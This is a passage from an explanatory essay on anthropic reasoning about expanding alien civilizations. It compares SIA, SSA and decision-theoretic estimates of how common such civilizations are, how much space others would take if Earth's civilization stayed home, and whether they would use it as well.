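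With Olson's starting assumption, the probability density of x becomes e^(−x), so every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely for the unclaimed share of today's universe. Someone who began uncertain about the appearance rate across a hundred orders of magnitude would end up 80% sure that civilizations have claimed between 10% and 90% of the universe.

Olson's result gives a probability of 1 − v³ that at least one expanding civilization is visible in our sky, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. The probability is 88% at half the speed of light and 27% at nine-tenths. Astronomers have seen none, but they have not yet searched thoroughly at the relevant distances. Even if a perfect search of the whole sky found nothing, Olson would still expect civilizations expanding at half light speed to eventually fill about 95% of the universe. At a tenth of light speed, the figure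 would be only about 14%.

Olson considers SIA the weakest part of this argument. Critics of SIA often cite a thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher," who is so sure the universe contains as many observers as possible that he keeps betting on it even as experiments go against him. In Olson's model, the empty space around us prevents SIA from favoring ever larger numbers. But it is still suspicious that a rule can turn near-total ignorance into an estimate good to about three orders of magnitude without any new observation of the sky.

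SSA has its own problems. It requires a forecast of how many civilizations will arise in the remote future, which depends on whether small stars can support life. It can also give odd results. Olson points out that learning the early universe was hostile to life can raise an SSA estimate of how common expanding civilizations are.

### Comparing the rules in one model

Tristan Cook applied all three rules to the same model in his 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The model has eight unknowns. Four describe evolution: the number of hard steps, their average difficulty, the time easier steps take, and the chance that a planet meets any requirements it has only one opportunity to meet. Two describe habitability: the longest any planet stays habitable, and how hospitable the early universe was. The last two are the fraction of civilizations at our stage that become grabby and the speed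 at which they expand.

Cook gave each unknown a prior, a set of probabilities for its possible values before taking the evidence into account. He used three versions. Under the "bullish" prior, there are probably few hard steps and therefore many civilizations, while under the "bearish" prior there are probably many steps and few civilizations. He chose the "balanced" prior to resemble the estimates of Sandberg and colleagues. It gives roughly even odds that regions the size of the observable universe produce, on average, less than one civilization at our stage.

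He then updated on the date of humanity's appearance, Earth's past and remaining habitable time, and the absence of visible grabby civilizations. The resulting weight on our being alone in the observable universe was:

| Rule | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |
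| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, only civilizations not yet grabby | 64% | 85% | 92% |

Under any of the rules, the evidence excludes worlds so crowded that light from grabby civilizations would already have reached everyone. Those worlds made up 26% of the balanced prior. Among the remaining worlds, SIA gives one with a million civilizations like ours a million times the weight, per unit of prior probability, of one with a single such civilization. As a result, crowded worlds far outweigh sparse ones under all three priors. SSA doesn't favor a world for having more civilizations like ours. Nor does it penalize a world where humanity is the only civilization that ever reaches our stage, because humanity is then perfectly typical of such civilizations.

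Of a million worlds drawn at random from the model, the one that best fitted the evidence under SIA had about 7,000 grabby civilizations per region the size of the observable universe. They already held 22% of space and expanded at 80% of light speed. The same world fitted best under SSA with the narrower reference class. But we were still more likely to be alone under SSA, because only a small part of Cook's prior covers worlds crowded enough to create a deadline and empty enough to allow for us. The 85% therefore depends heavily on that prior.

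The two ADT rows are weights for making decisions, not beliefs. Cook assumes that the choices of civilizations that go on to expand matter most, and he weights each world by the resources such a civilization would win. On that basis, total utilitarians should act as if other grabby civilizations will almost certainly share the space within our reach, with only about 40 of them in a region of that size. Average utilitarians should act as if there are probably none, because in a world with many large civilizations, one more has little effect on average welfare.

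Simple models of what happens when civilizations meet can reverse both pieces of advice. If civilizations are very likely to fight over everything within reach, total utilitarians should act as if they are alone, because war makes crowded worlds less valuable to influence. If trade is profitable enough, average utilitarians should act as if other civilizations exist, because a trading civilization can influence resources that others control. Cook prefers ADT and finds total utilitarianism more appealing, but he worries that the universe may be infinite, which would make sums of welfare hard to compare and might require something closer to averaging.

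### The dispute over long-lived planets

The SSA results also depend on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. Cook's main prior makes this less likely than not. He also tried a prior with only a 0.3% chance that every planet's habitable period ends within 10 billion years. SSA raised that chance to 55%, because Earth is more typical if habitable periods are short. Under this prior, the probability that we are alone fell from 85% to 58%. Cook concludes that if planets around long-lived stars can certainly support advanced life, SSA also makes it likely that we will have grabby neighbors. The question hardly matters for SIA, or for ADT with total utilitarianism.

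Cook says the Hanson model implicitly uses SSA, but his own SSA calculation does not reproduce the model's conclusion that grabby civilizations lie in our future. He thinks Hanson and colleagues changed reference class partway through their argument.

Cook thinks the argument that humanity is early should compare humanity with the same class of civilizations throughout. The estimate of roughly three to eight hard steps, based on Earth's history, compares humanity only with civilizations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth. The claim that humanity is early instead relies on a comparison with all civilizations, including those on planets that last far longer. Among civilizations on Earth-like planets, humanity is not especially early, because star formation is winding down and all of them will have appeared within about 50 billion years. If the comparison includes all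 civilizations, humanity's position on a short-lived planet is itself evidence against many hard steps.

Suppose half of all habitable planets stay habitable for 5 billion years and half for 100 billion. With one hard step, a long-lived planet is 20 times as likely to produce a civilization, so about one civilization in 21 arises on a short-lived planet like ours. With six hard steps, a long-lived planet is 20⁶ times as likely to produce one, so only about one civilization in 64 million arises on a short-lived planet. Someone who is sure that long-lived planets are habitable should therefore conclude that hard steps are few, unless something prevents most of those later civilizations from appearing.

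Hanson replied in July 2022, in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, that grabby civilizations would prevent it. He agreed that without a deadline we must accept either few hard steps or short-lived planets. But he had offered the deadline as an alternative to both, so he thought Cook's example only restated the puzzle. He also objected that Cook's priors largely excluded the cases in dispute. By Hanson's count, the three priors have medians of zero, one and three hard steps, and their median for the longest habitable period is about 10 billion years, although the typical planet lasts about 5,000 billion. Even when Cook allowed for longer-lived planets, about 60% of the final probability fell on scenarios with less than one grabby civilization per observable universe, too few to impose a deadline.

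In the online discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk report, Cook conceded that his prior on hard steps was naive because it ignored what biologists can say about the difficulty of particular steps. But he showed that a deadline solves only part of the problem. If planets have been habitable since 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations fill space by 20 billion, a long-lived planet still has 15 billion years, three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, it is 729 times as likely as Earth to produce a civilization. In one of his examples, about 5,200 grabby civilizations did set a deadline, but observations like ours were some 10,000 times less typical in that universe than in a neighboring case with almost none.

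Cook's argument about reference classes is more convincing, and his reply shows that a deadline makes humanity less unusual but still not typical. Hanson is right that the 85% depends heavily on the priors. Another commenter suggested that both men may overrate long-lived planets. Hanson has written elsewhere that the chance of completing all the hard steps depends on the volume in which life can exist, the energy available to it, and time, all raised to the same power. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long but gives life a tenth of the energy would have no advantage. If small stars generally provide less energy for life, humanity is less early than it seems, and SSA gives less reason to expect neighbors.

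### SIA doomsday

SIA makes neighbors likely, but it also lowers the chance that a civilization like ours will ever expand. SIA favors a Milky Way full of civilizations at our stage, yet we see none that have gone further, so something must usually stop them. Katja Grace described an early version of this argument in 2010 and called it "SIA doomsday." Olson and Ord derived a precise version for civilizations that spread between galaxies in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021).

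Let q be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that eventually expand. Today's empty space limits how many expanding civilizations there can have been, but not how many stayed home. If half of civilizations expand, there are two at our stage for every one that expands, and if 1% do, there are 100. A low q therefore leaves room for more civilizations like ours, and SIA favors it in exact proportion. If P(q) is the probability we first gave to each value of q, the update is

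P(q) → P(q)/q,

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Someone who began with equal confidence in 50% and 1% would end up 98% confident in 1%. If expansion requires a civilization to pass several independent tests, such as surviving a dangerous technology and then choosing to leave home, the same update applies to each test. The result assumes that the rate at which civilizations reach our stage is uncertain over many orders of magnitude.

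Sandberg and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the Fermi paradox gives little reason for pessimism about human survival. In their calculation, the lack of visible aliens mostly lowers their estimate of the factor they know least about, the origin of life. Their median estimate of the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their median for how long civilizations last falls by a factor of two at most. Under SIA, however, our existence is evidence that civilizations at our stage are common, so the explanation is more likely to be something that stops them later.

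The same reasoning favors slow travel, since slow expanders leave more room for civilizations like ours. The update is P(v) → P(v)/v³, where v is the maximum expansion speed, so equal confidence in 10% and 90% of light speed becomes 99.9% confidence in the slower one. Olson and Ord treat this as a test of SIA and the model. If engineers find that very fast spacecraft are practical, at least one of them is wrong, and the pessimism about survival loses its support too. A complete sky survey that found no expanding civilizations would cancel the shift toward low speeds, but it would not change the estimate of q. Only successful expansion would change that estimate, and by then the information would be too late to help.

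The SIA doomsday argument raises the probability of some failures but not others, and the difference matters for relinquishment. Olson and Ord count as a failure anything that keeps a civilization from expanding, including a voluntary decision to give up technology. A plague that ends a civilization before it expands leaves room for others like it to evolve, so under SIA we should expect such failures to be more common. A misaligned AI that settles other galaxies takes up that room, and Cook counts it as a grabby civilization. The argument therefore gives no reason to raise the probability of an expanding catastrophe, and if anything it lowers that probability.

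Simulations complicate the argument further. Cook estimates that a civilization holding the Virgo Supercluster could simulate as many people as will have lived on Earth before any expansion, using 10⁻¹⁷ of its resources for one second. If expanding civilizations do this even occasionally, most observers like us are simulated, and SIA favors worlds with many successful civilizations to run the simulations. One participant in the Center on Long-Term Risk discussion called SIA doomsday self-undermining for this reason, and Cook agreed that with simulations in the model, SIA no longer implies that most civilizations at our stage fail. Another participant replied that this would be little comfort, because we would then probably be living in a short-lived simulation that never expands either. If we assume we are not in a simulation, the original argument still applies.

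For a total utilitarian who uses ADT, the pessimism cancels out in decisions about expansion. If 1% of civilizations expand instead of 50%, there are 50 times as many copies of us making the choice, but each has one-fiftieth the chance of reaching another galaxy, so the original estimate of q should guide the decision. In Cook's example of a world that such a person should bet on, about 90% of civilizations at our stage become grabby, compared with about 2.5% in the world that best fits SIA.

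## How much of the space we left alone would others take?

Earth's civilization would gain less from expanding if other civilizations exist, for two reasons. First, it could claim less space, because its frontier stops wherever another civilization has arrived first. Second, if it stayed home, others would eventually settle part of the space it could have claimed. The displacement share, d, is the fraction of that space they would take.

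Suppose Earth's civilization could claim 100 million galaxies before it ran into its neighbors. If others would have settled 70 million of those in its absence, d is 70%, and expansion from Earth adds only 30 million galaxies to the total settled.

Displacement matters far more for relinquishment than the limit on territory does. A civilization that uses only its own star has about 10⁻²⁰ of the resources it could win in an empty universe. If neighbors cut the territory it could win to a twentieth, its own star still provides only 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the resources it could win by expanding. But if d is 70%, others settle 70% of the territory it leaves alone. Staying home could then lose far less value, depending on how well the others use the space.

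### A simple model of crowding

In the simplest case, every civilization starts at the same moment and expands at the same speed, so they all have the same maximum range. Let D be the average number of other civilizations that start within that range of any given point. The probability that none of them ever reaches the point is e^(−D).

Earth's civilization reaches a point first if nobody else started closer to it. Averaged over all the points within Earth's range, the probability of this is (1 − e^(−D))/D, which is therefore the share of its reachable space that Earth's civilization can claim. The part of that claim that nobody else would ever have reached is e^(−D) divided by this share, so

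d = 1 − D e^(−D) / (1 − e^(−D)).

| Other civilizations within range (D) | Share of reachable space Earth's civilization claims | Displacement share (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 3 | 32% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | over 99.9% |

A hundredfold increase in D takes d from near 0 to near 1. Our uncertainty about how common civilizations are spans much more than a factor of 100, so d is probably close to either 0 or 1. An average of, say, 64% mostly reflects how likely we think each case is.

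The value of d also depends on when civilizations start expanding. If Earth's civilization set out when all the others had nearly reached the limits of their range, it could claim only the gaps between them. Its territory might be small, but d would be close to zero because nobody else could ever have reached those gaps. A realistic estimate therefore requires a model of when civilizations appear as well as how many there are.

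### Finnveden's simulation

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) uses such a model to estimate both effects. Finnveden began with the rate at which Earth-like planets form. Star formation peaked a few billion years after the Big Bang and has declined since. Earth-like planets need heavy elements made by earlier stars, so he put the peak of their formation about two billion years after that of stars. He assumed that civilizations take an average of 4.55 billion years to appear on a new planet, as ours did, with a standard deviation of one billion years. He also assumed that their probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and stop every 300 million years to regain the speed they lose as the universe expands.

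With these inputs, a civilization from any of about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets could have reached the Milky Way by now. Apparently none has. Let f be the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce an expanding civilization, and let N be 1.74 × 10¹⁶. The probability that nobody has reached us is

(1 − f)ᴺ ≈ e^(−fN).

This probability is about 3 in 100 million if f is 10⁻¹⁵, and 84% if f is 10⁻¹⁷. Our unclaimed galaxy is therefore strong evidence against high values of f but almost no evidence against low ones.

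Finnveden then weighted each value of f by the number of civilizations like ours that it implies. He prefers ADT with total utilitarianism, but SIA gives the same numbers. If each order of magnitude of f has about the same prior probability, its final weight is proportional to f × e^(−fN). This is Olson's formula, x × e^(−x), with x = fN.

The median value of f is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, or one expanding civilization for every 26 quadrillion Earth-like planets. This estimate hardly depends on the prior for how often life begins. Finnveden compared a prior centered on life starting once per 10¹⁰⁰ planets with one centered on once per planet, and the median moved only from 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

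To find out which civilization would reach each galaxy first, he simulated a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light years, large enough to include any civilization whose probes could ever meet ours. The sphere contains about 400 billion galaxies, too many to track individually, so he used 100,000 random points. Each point stands for about four million galaxies. The simulation runs from the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old, when hardly any planets are still forming. At each step, every unclaimed point has a small chance of producing a civilization, which then spreads to every point it can reach. The program records the earliest arrival at each point and leaves out any civilization that would already have reached Earth.

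The simulation leaves out Earth's civilization, so Finnveden compared the simulated arrival times with the times at which probes leaving Earth now would arrive. Where Earth's probes would arrive first, he assumed that Earth's civilization would keep the space. That space counts as displaced if another civilization arrives later in the simulation. Otherwise, it would have stayed empty. The displaced space includes regions where a new civilization would have evolved if Earth's had left them alone.

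On average, Earth's civilization gets about 5% of the space it could reach. Other civilizations would eventually have taken 64% of that share, and the remaining 36% would have stayed empty. Expansion from Earth therefore increases the settled share of the reachable universe by less than 2 percentage points. At 80% of light speed, about 10 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies are within range, so Earth's civilization would claim around 500 million, of which some 180 million would otherwise have stayed empty.

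The averages combine very different possible worlds. At the median value of f, Earth's civilization gets only 0.5% of the space it could reach, and others would eventually have taken nearly all of that. Its average share is about ten times larger because some worlds have far fewer civilizations. Even a 1% chance of having the whole reachable universe to ourselves adds one percentage point to the average. These unlikely, sparsely settled worlds account for most of the space that would have stayed empty.

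### How timing changes the result

Finnveden repeated the calculation with different assumptions:

| Assumption | Displacement share |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 64% |
| Civilizations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to appear | 60% |
| Civilizations take 4.55 to 8 billion years to appear | 73% |
| Planets form without the two-billion-year delay, and civilizations take 2 to 4.55 billion years | 49% |
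| Planets form two billion years later than in the main scenario, and civilizations take 4.55 to 8 billion years | 81% |
| Probes start at 80% of light speed and never regain lost speed | 51% |
| Probes travel at 50% of light speed, and we would see other civilizations from a distance | 56% |

Timing matters because our unclaimed galaxy is evidence only about the past. If planets formed early and civilizations evolve quickly, most chances for a civilization to arise have already passed. The fact that nobody has reached us would then suggest that expanding civilizations are rare and that few more will appear. If planets formed late and civilizations evolve slowly, the same fact rules out much less, and many civilizations may be about to appear.

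SIA and ADT also affect how much weight to give each of these scenarios. Late planet formation allows more civilizations to arise when ours did and gives them more space in total. Finnveden calculated that the late scenario should get about 7.5 times as much weight as the main one, and the main one six times as much as the early one. If the three seemed equally likely before this weighting, the weighted average of d would be about 78%. Astronomical evidence about when planets formed could outweigh this adjustment.

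In the online discussion of his essay, Finnveden said he had little confidence in his exact estimates of f but thought d was probably between 30% and 95%. A change in f largely cancels out, because whatever makes civilizations rarer or more common in the future must also fit the absence of visitors so far. He was less sure about two other assumptions. Travel between galaxies might be impossible, or life might have become much more common quite suddenly, for example because gamma-ray bursts, which sterilized planets in the early universe, became less frequent. Such a sudden change would make the absence of visitors so far weaker evidence about the future.

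One commenter accepted the general approach but doubted that it could narrow f to less than a few orders of magnitude. He pointed out that much or most of our expected impact might then come from worlds where we hardly overlap with anyone. This worry is reasonable because the sparse worlds contribute so much space. If f were even ten times lower than the median, Earth's civilization could claim far more space, and others would take less of that space if it didn't.

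### Territory in Cook's model

If no civilization expanded from Earth, others might settle some of the space that Earth's civilization could have claimed. Cook examined how much they would settle in a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Under SIA, they would settle most of it. Under SSA, or for an average utilitarian who uses ADT, they would probably settle almost none.

Earth's civilization would win very different amounts of territory in Cook's two example worlds:

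| | World that best fits SIA | World to bet on under ADT |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding civilizations per region the size of the observable universe | 7,000 | 150 |
| Share of the affectable universe that Earth's civilization would claim | 0.1% | 31% |
| Share of expanding civilizations with more territory than Earth's | 62% | 20% |
| Median time until one becomes visible from Earth | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

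Even in the crowded world, Earth's civilization would claim the whole Laniakea Supercluster, a structure of at least 100,000 galaxies that includes the Milky Way. In the sparser world, its territory would be about 300 times larger.

The two worlds differ so much because SIA weights depend only on how many civilizations are in our position, while Cook's ADT weights also depend on how much space each would win. Including space shifts the weight toward sparser worlds, but not all the way to empty ones, because an empty world contains few copies of us.

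Cook's model has the same sharp transition as the simple one. Civilizations eventually fill either almost none of space or all of it, except in a narrow band of combinations of the number and difficulty of the hard steps.

### The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis

Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, called the idea of a high displacement share the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, we should assume when making decisions that others will eventually take most of the resources our descendants could have had, whether or not our descendants ever leave home. Later in the same series of posts, he estimated that the hypothesis is 84% correct, or 64% on more conservative assumptions. These figures are estimates of d, because by "84% correct" he means that others would recover 84% of those resources.

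The 64% is Finnveden's result. Riché derived the 84% by measuring the area under the curve in one of Cook's published graphs, and his estimate by eye was about 82%. The gap between 64% and 84% therefore reflects differences between the two original models. Finnveden assumes that each planet either succeeds or fails at producing a civilization after roughly the time Earth took. Because planet formation is declining, this assumption makes our civilization fairly late, and late civilizations are more likely to claim space that nobody else would reach. Cook includes hard steps and considers planets that last much longer than Earth.

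Riché's estimates vary much more with how he weights the possible worlds than with whose model he uses:

| What the estimate counts | Based on Finnveden | Based on Cook |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects only, worlds weighted by probability | At most 1% | At most 50% |
| Direct effects only, worlds also weighted by the space we would claim | Probably below 1% | Probably below 50% |
| Exact copies of us, worlds weighted by the number of copies | Probably slightly above 64% | 90% |
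| Exact copies of us, worlds also weighted by the space they would claim | 64% | 84% |

He concludes that the hypothesis is mostly incorrect for someone who counts only the direct causal effects of a decision, but mostly correct for someone who also counts the same decision made by exact copies of them elsewhere in the universe. In *Decision relevance of worlds and ADT implementations* (2025), another post in the series, he treats these choices about what to count as different ways of betting on which world we live in.

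### Two worlds, four answers

An example shows why the weighting matters so much. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In world A, the universe is otherwise empty, and Earth's civilization would claim 1 unit of space. In world B, the universe is crowded, so Earth's civilization would claim only 0.05 units, and others would take all of that space if we stayed home.

The displacement share is 0 in world A and 100% in world B, so a simple average gives 50%. But this average treats 0.05 units as if they were as important as a whole unit. If we give up expansion, we have a 50% chance of losing 1 unit that nobody else will use and a 50% chance of losing 0.05 units that somebody else will. What matters for an expected-value calculation is

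d = (expected space others would take) / (expected space we would claim).

This gives 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. The empty world dominates because almost everything we could hope to claim is there.

Now suppose world B contains 100 times as many copies of us as world A. If the copies all choose as we do, 100 × 0.05 = 5 units are at stake in world B for every unit in world A. The displacement share becomes 5/(1 + 5), or about 83%. If we instead weighted the worlds by the number of copies, ignoring how much space each would claim, the share would be 100/101, or about 99%.

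Finnveden's 64% and Riché's 84% both correspond to the 83% in this example. All three are weighted by the number of copies and by the space each copy would claim. This weighting is right for someone who wants to maximize total value and thinks that value grows in proportion to space. Using the 90% or the 99% instead would be a mistake, because in those figures each copy has the same weight regardless of how much space it could claim.

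### Should copies count?

Someone who cares only about the direct effects of a decision can also get 83%. Under SIA, our existence makes world B 100 times as likely as world A. The expected space we would claim in world B is then five times as large as in world A, even if we ignore our copies. Riché's low estimates therefore apply only to people who reject SIA and don't count their copies' choices. Accepting SIA and also counting those choices would be a mistake, because it would count the same copies twice and raise d in the example to 99.8%.

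The argument from copies requires an enormous universe. Cook cites physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that the nearest exact copy of any given person is about 10^(10²⁹) meters away. No signal could ever travel between them, so the argument depends entirely on both making the same choice. People who find this argument unconvincing and also reject SIA should think d is probably below 50%. On Finnveden's conservative assumptions about how life begins, they should think it is below 1%.

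Riché argues that even people who are unsure whether to count copies should act as if they do. A decision affects a vast number of civilizations if copies count but only one if they don't, so the larger stakes could outweigh a low probability that copies count. He admits that this comparison is not fully rigorous, and it has the same weakness as other arguments that let a small chance of enormous stakes settle a decision. It also requires a common scale for value under two different theories of choice, and there is no agreed way to construct one.

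He also thinks his estimate is too low because it counts only exact copies. Our choices may resemble those of civilizations that differ from ours in some ways, such as when they arose. Exact copies cannot exist where somebody has already claimed the space, but near copies could have arisen earlier, before a crowded universe filled up. Including them would give crowded worlds more weight and raise d. The size of the increase depends on how closely the choices of different civilizations match, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

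### Slower expansion

In Finnveden's model, slower travel doesn't lower d if probes can keep regaining the speed they lose. Suppose every civilization's probes were ten times slower. Only a thousandth as many planets could have sent probes to us by now, so the absence of visitors would be compatible with expanding civilizations being a thousand times more common. Each of those civilizations would cover a thousandth of the volume in the future, which would cancel out the increase in their number.

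They do not cancel if probes coast after launch, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. A probe that starts at 80% of light speed slows to 56% after ten billion years. This slowing affects long future journeys more than the journeys that could already have brought somebody to us, so fewer others reach the space we leave alone and d falls to 51%. Finnveden considers this scenario less plausible because civilizations would gain so much by having their probes stop and accelerate again. If they could instead launch probes at 99.9% of light speed, the probes would lose almost no speed and d would return to about 64%.

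Slow travel also matters if we would notice distant civilizations, because the empty sky is then further evidence that slow expanders are rare. If they travel at half the speed of light, this evidence lowers d to 56%. At 80% of the speed of light, they would arrive so soon after their light that the evidence barely changes the result.

### Resources that decay before others arrive

The displacement share measures space, but a galaxy may contain less of value by the time others get there. Riché suggests they might arrive anywhere from almost immediately to more than 40 billion years after Earth's civilization would have. During the longer delays, many Sun-like stars our descendants could have used would burn out, though the smallest stars would hardly change.

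How much this matters depends on where civilizations get their energy. If they rely on starlight, much of it could be gone after a long delay. If they can use gas that has not yet formed stars, or dark matter, most of the resources will still be there. Riché's speculative guess is that decay destroys about 6% of the resources on average, which would lower his estimate of d from 84% to 79%. A civilization that depended entirely on bright stars would lose considerably more.

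### A later species on Earth

Finnveden and Cook consider only replacements from other planets. Earth should remain habitable for another one to two billion years, and Riché points out that another intelligent species could evolve here and settle space. He thinks this might raise d substantially, even in a universe with no other civilizations.

A successor on Earth would make the most difference in an otherwise empty universe. The volume within reach of Earth shrinks slowly, so a species setting out 100 million years from now would lose only about 2% of it, and one setting out in a billion years would lose nearly a fifth. If the later species had a 10% chance of appearing and expanding, d would rise from zero to about 8%. In a crowded universe, others would already be taking most of the space, so a successor on Earth would change d much less.

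The chance of a successor depends on why intelligence took so long to evolve here. If the last step was hard, evolution is unlikely to repeat it in the time that remains. In Cook's world that best fits SIA, each hard step takes 75 billion years on average, so the chance of completing one within a billion years is about 1.3%. The odds are better if Mills and colleagues are right that intelligent life appeared when Earth's surface became able to support it, since Earth is already suitable. Riché also cites research suggesting that complex brains have evolved more than once and that intelligence tends to increase over time. But no other lineage has developed advanced technology, so a successor within the next billion years is far from assured.

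A successor is also more likely after some outcomes than others. A plague that killed only humans would leave apes, crows and octopuses to continue evolving, while a disaster that destroyed most complex life might leave too little time for a successor to evolve. If humanity survived but gave up space settlement, it would still occupy the planet and, for as long as it did, might prevent any other species from developing the technology it had rejected.

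## Would others make as much of that space as our descendants would?

The displacement share, d, measures how much of the space others would take, but not what they would do with it. The relative alien value, a, is the value others create per unit of space, where a successful Earth civilization creates 1. Each unit that a successful Earth civilization settles therefore adds

1 − d × a

to the value of the universe.

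Estimates of *a* run from just under 1 to a tiny fraction, and some people think it is negative. Jim Buhler writes in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* (2023) that several people have modeled how aliens would spread, but he knew of nobody studying what they would value, which he considers no harder. One reader objected that a future superintelligent AI could answer the question far better than we can. That is a good reason to postpone most decisions that depend on the answer, but not the decision whether to give up advanced AI, because a civilization that gives it up will never have a superintelligent AI to answer the question.

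### The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis

Riché thinks other expanding civilizations would create about as much expected value per unit of space as Earth's would. He calls this the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis in his series *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (2025). He starts from the principle of mediocrity, that we should assume we are typical until we have evidence otherwise. Guttman had already used the average expanding civilization as the best first guess about our own in *Alien Counterfactuals* (2022).

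Riché then argues in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025) that the aliens who matter here are much less varied than aliens in general. He considers only civilizations that go on to hold a lot of space, and within each one only the people who determine what it becomes. He defines these people as the smallest group whose traits would give 80% of the predictive power we would get from knowing the traits of the whole civilization. On Earth, this group might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or 10,000 people if power is less concentrated.

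These people come out of a long series of contests in which the winners take most of what follows. Life based on carbon and water probably produces civilizations sooner than any other kind, so it probably claims most of the space. Its planet must be large enough to hold an atmosphere but small enough for big animals to move. The species that wins is probably a social predator that lives on land and learns from its own kind. Later, regions with good farmland and transport outgrow the rest, countries that reward science overtake those that don't, and a few technology companies gain the money and computing power to build the first superintelligent AIs.

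Riché adds that evolution tends to find the same solutions to the same problems. Helping relatives, returning favors and protecting one's reputation benefit individuals in almost any social species. In large shared projects, some members are tempted to let others do the work, so societies that punish freeloaders should do better on any planet.

All this is better evidence that aliens could cooperate and build things than that they would use galaxies well. Humans cooperate for the reasons Riché lists but still disagree about whether animals matter, or whether a large population is better than a small one. A species could keep its promises and punish freeloaders, yet care nothing for beings that can't return a favor. The argument about the later contests also relies heavily on the history of one planet. Riché says he did not review the arguments against his case, and claims only that alien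 values are more constrained than people tend to suppose.

Finnveden's work on the Fermi paradox gives another reason to expect other civilizations to resemble ours to some extent. SIA and ADT both favor worlds with many civilizations like ours, and in most of those worlds, life tends to develop roughly as it did here. For example, life on Earth probably began with RNA, so we should raise our estimate of how often it begins that way elsewhere. But the resemblance would include our faults. Finnveden points out that humanity's many wars are some evidence that other intelligent species fight wars too.

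### How far uncertainty can take the argument

Riché argues mainly from how little we know. Nobody can say what consciousness is, or how a species' early history affects what its descendants value billions of years later. Even if we found a way humans differ from aliens, we could hardly tell whether it would make the distant future better or worse. He therefore expects any such difference to change the estimate very little, and guesses that others would create 95% to 99% as much value per unit of space as Earth's civilization. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* (Riché, 2025), he calls this figure speculative and uses a slightly more cautious 90% in his calculations.

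If we are unsure whether our descendants or others would create more value per unit of space, the two expected values are equal only if that uncertainty is balanced. Suppose there is a 10% chance that our descendants would create ten times as much as others, and a 90% chance that both would create the same amount. Our descendants would then create 1.9 times as much on average, so others would create only 53% as much as they would. The averages become equal again if we add a 10% chance that others would create ten times as much as our descendants. For others to reach 95%, we must think a large alien advantage is nearly as likely as a large human one. Mediocrity, the assumption that we are typical, is a reason to start by treating the two as equally likely, but anyone who judges the future by human values has some reason to expect human descendants to come closer to those values.

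Riché's percentage also differs from a. He compares others with the average outcome of an expanding civilization from Earth, including failures, whereas a is relative to a success. In his optimistic scenario, such a civilization has a two-in-three chance of being run according to good values and is otherwise worth nothing. If a success is worth 1, the average is 0.67, so others who create 90% as much as that average have an a of 0.6. In his pessimistic scenario, the chance is only about 2%, which makes a about 0.02. Someone who believes we are entirely typical can therefore still expect others to create far less than a successful Earth civilization would, since they too may fail, for instance by losing control of their AI.

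### Would different species agree about what matters?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. When a reader asked Riché whose values he had in mind, he suggested that under realism the goal is simply to find the best values. If aliens can discover the same moral truths we can, they may end up wanting to do the same things with their galaxies.

Whether aliens would accept the same moral truths as us depends on whether and how such truths influence anyone. Some realists think moral truths have no effect on the physical world, in which case they can't lead any species to believe them, and humans who do believe them have been lucky. Others think we perceive moral facts through something like empathy, which aliens might lack. The best case for agreement comes from philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who think morality follows from the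 nature of reasoning. Even then, aliens would have to reason in the required way and act on the conclusion.

Agreement is uncertain even among humans. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the claim that any society that survives will very probably become nearly ideal. If we can't assume that human societies will end up alike, we have even less reason to assume it of species with different bodies and histories.

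Anti-realists think there are no such truths, and that values come only from those who hold them. Riché argues that an impartial anti-realist should treat humans and aliens alike, even though anti-realism would seem to favor our descendants, who are more likely than aliens to share our values. Someone who values something, such as music, only because humans value it should, to be consistent, also value what aliens value only because their species does.

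If a goal matters because somebody has it, then a misaligned AI's goals matter too, and a galaxy that fulfilled them would be valuable. Riché doesn't accept that conclusion. We could exclude the AI by counting only the goals of conscious beings, but then we would be applying a standard of our own, which some aliens might also fail.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares understands impartiality differently. In a 2022 essay on the long-term future, he argued that concern for every being, whatever its species, is a human value that aliens may or may not share. He imagines a powerful species about to wipe out a weaker one. An impartial person cares about the welfare of both, but has no reason to care less about the victims as a compromise with the aggressors. This account is more convincing, because giving everyone's welfare equal weight does not require us to think everyone's aims equally good.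 Whether aliens would make as much of that space as our descendants would therefore remains an open question about what aliens are like.

### Can we steer our future toward something better?

In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online debate held that March, Riché asked for the best arguments against his hypothesis. The philosopher and AI researcher Tyler John replied that he has some control over what humans do in the future but none over what aliens do, so he can push the human future toward the outcomes he thinks best. He added that this push could matter a great deal because the best futures are far better than middling ones.

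There are good reasons to think the gap is large. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* treats the value of a future as the product of many factors, so doing badly on one can lose most of the possible value. A civilization that achieved 80% on each of ten factors would get only 11% of the greatest possible value. Forethought's *Better Futures* uses a similar figure to illustrate a future in which humanity survives but achieves 10% of what it could have.

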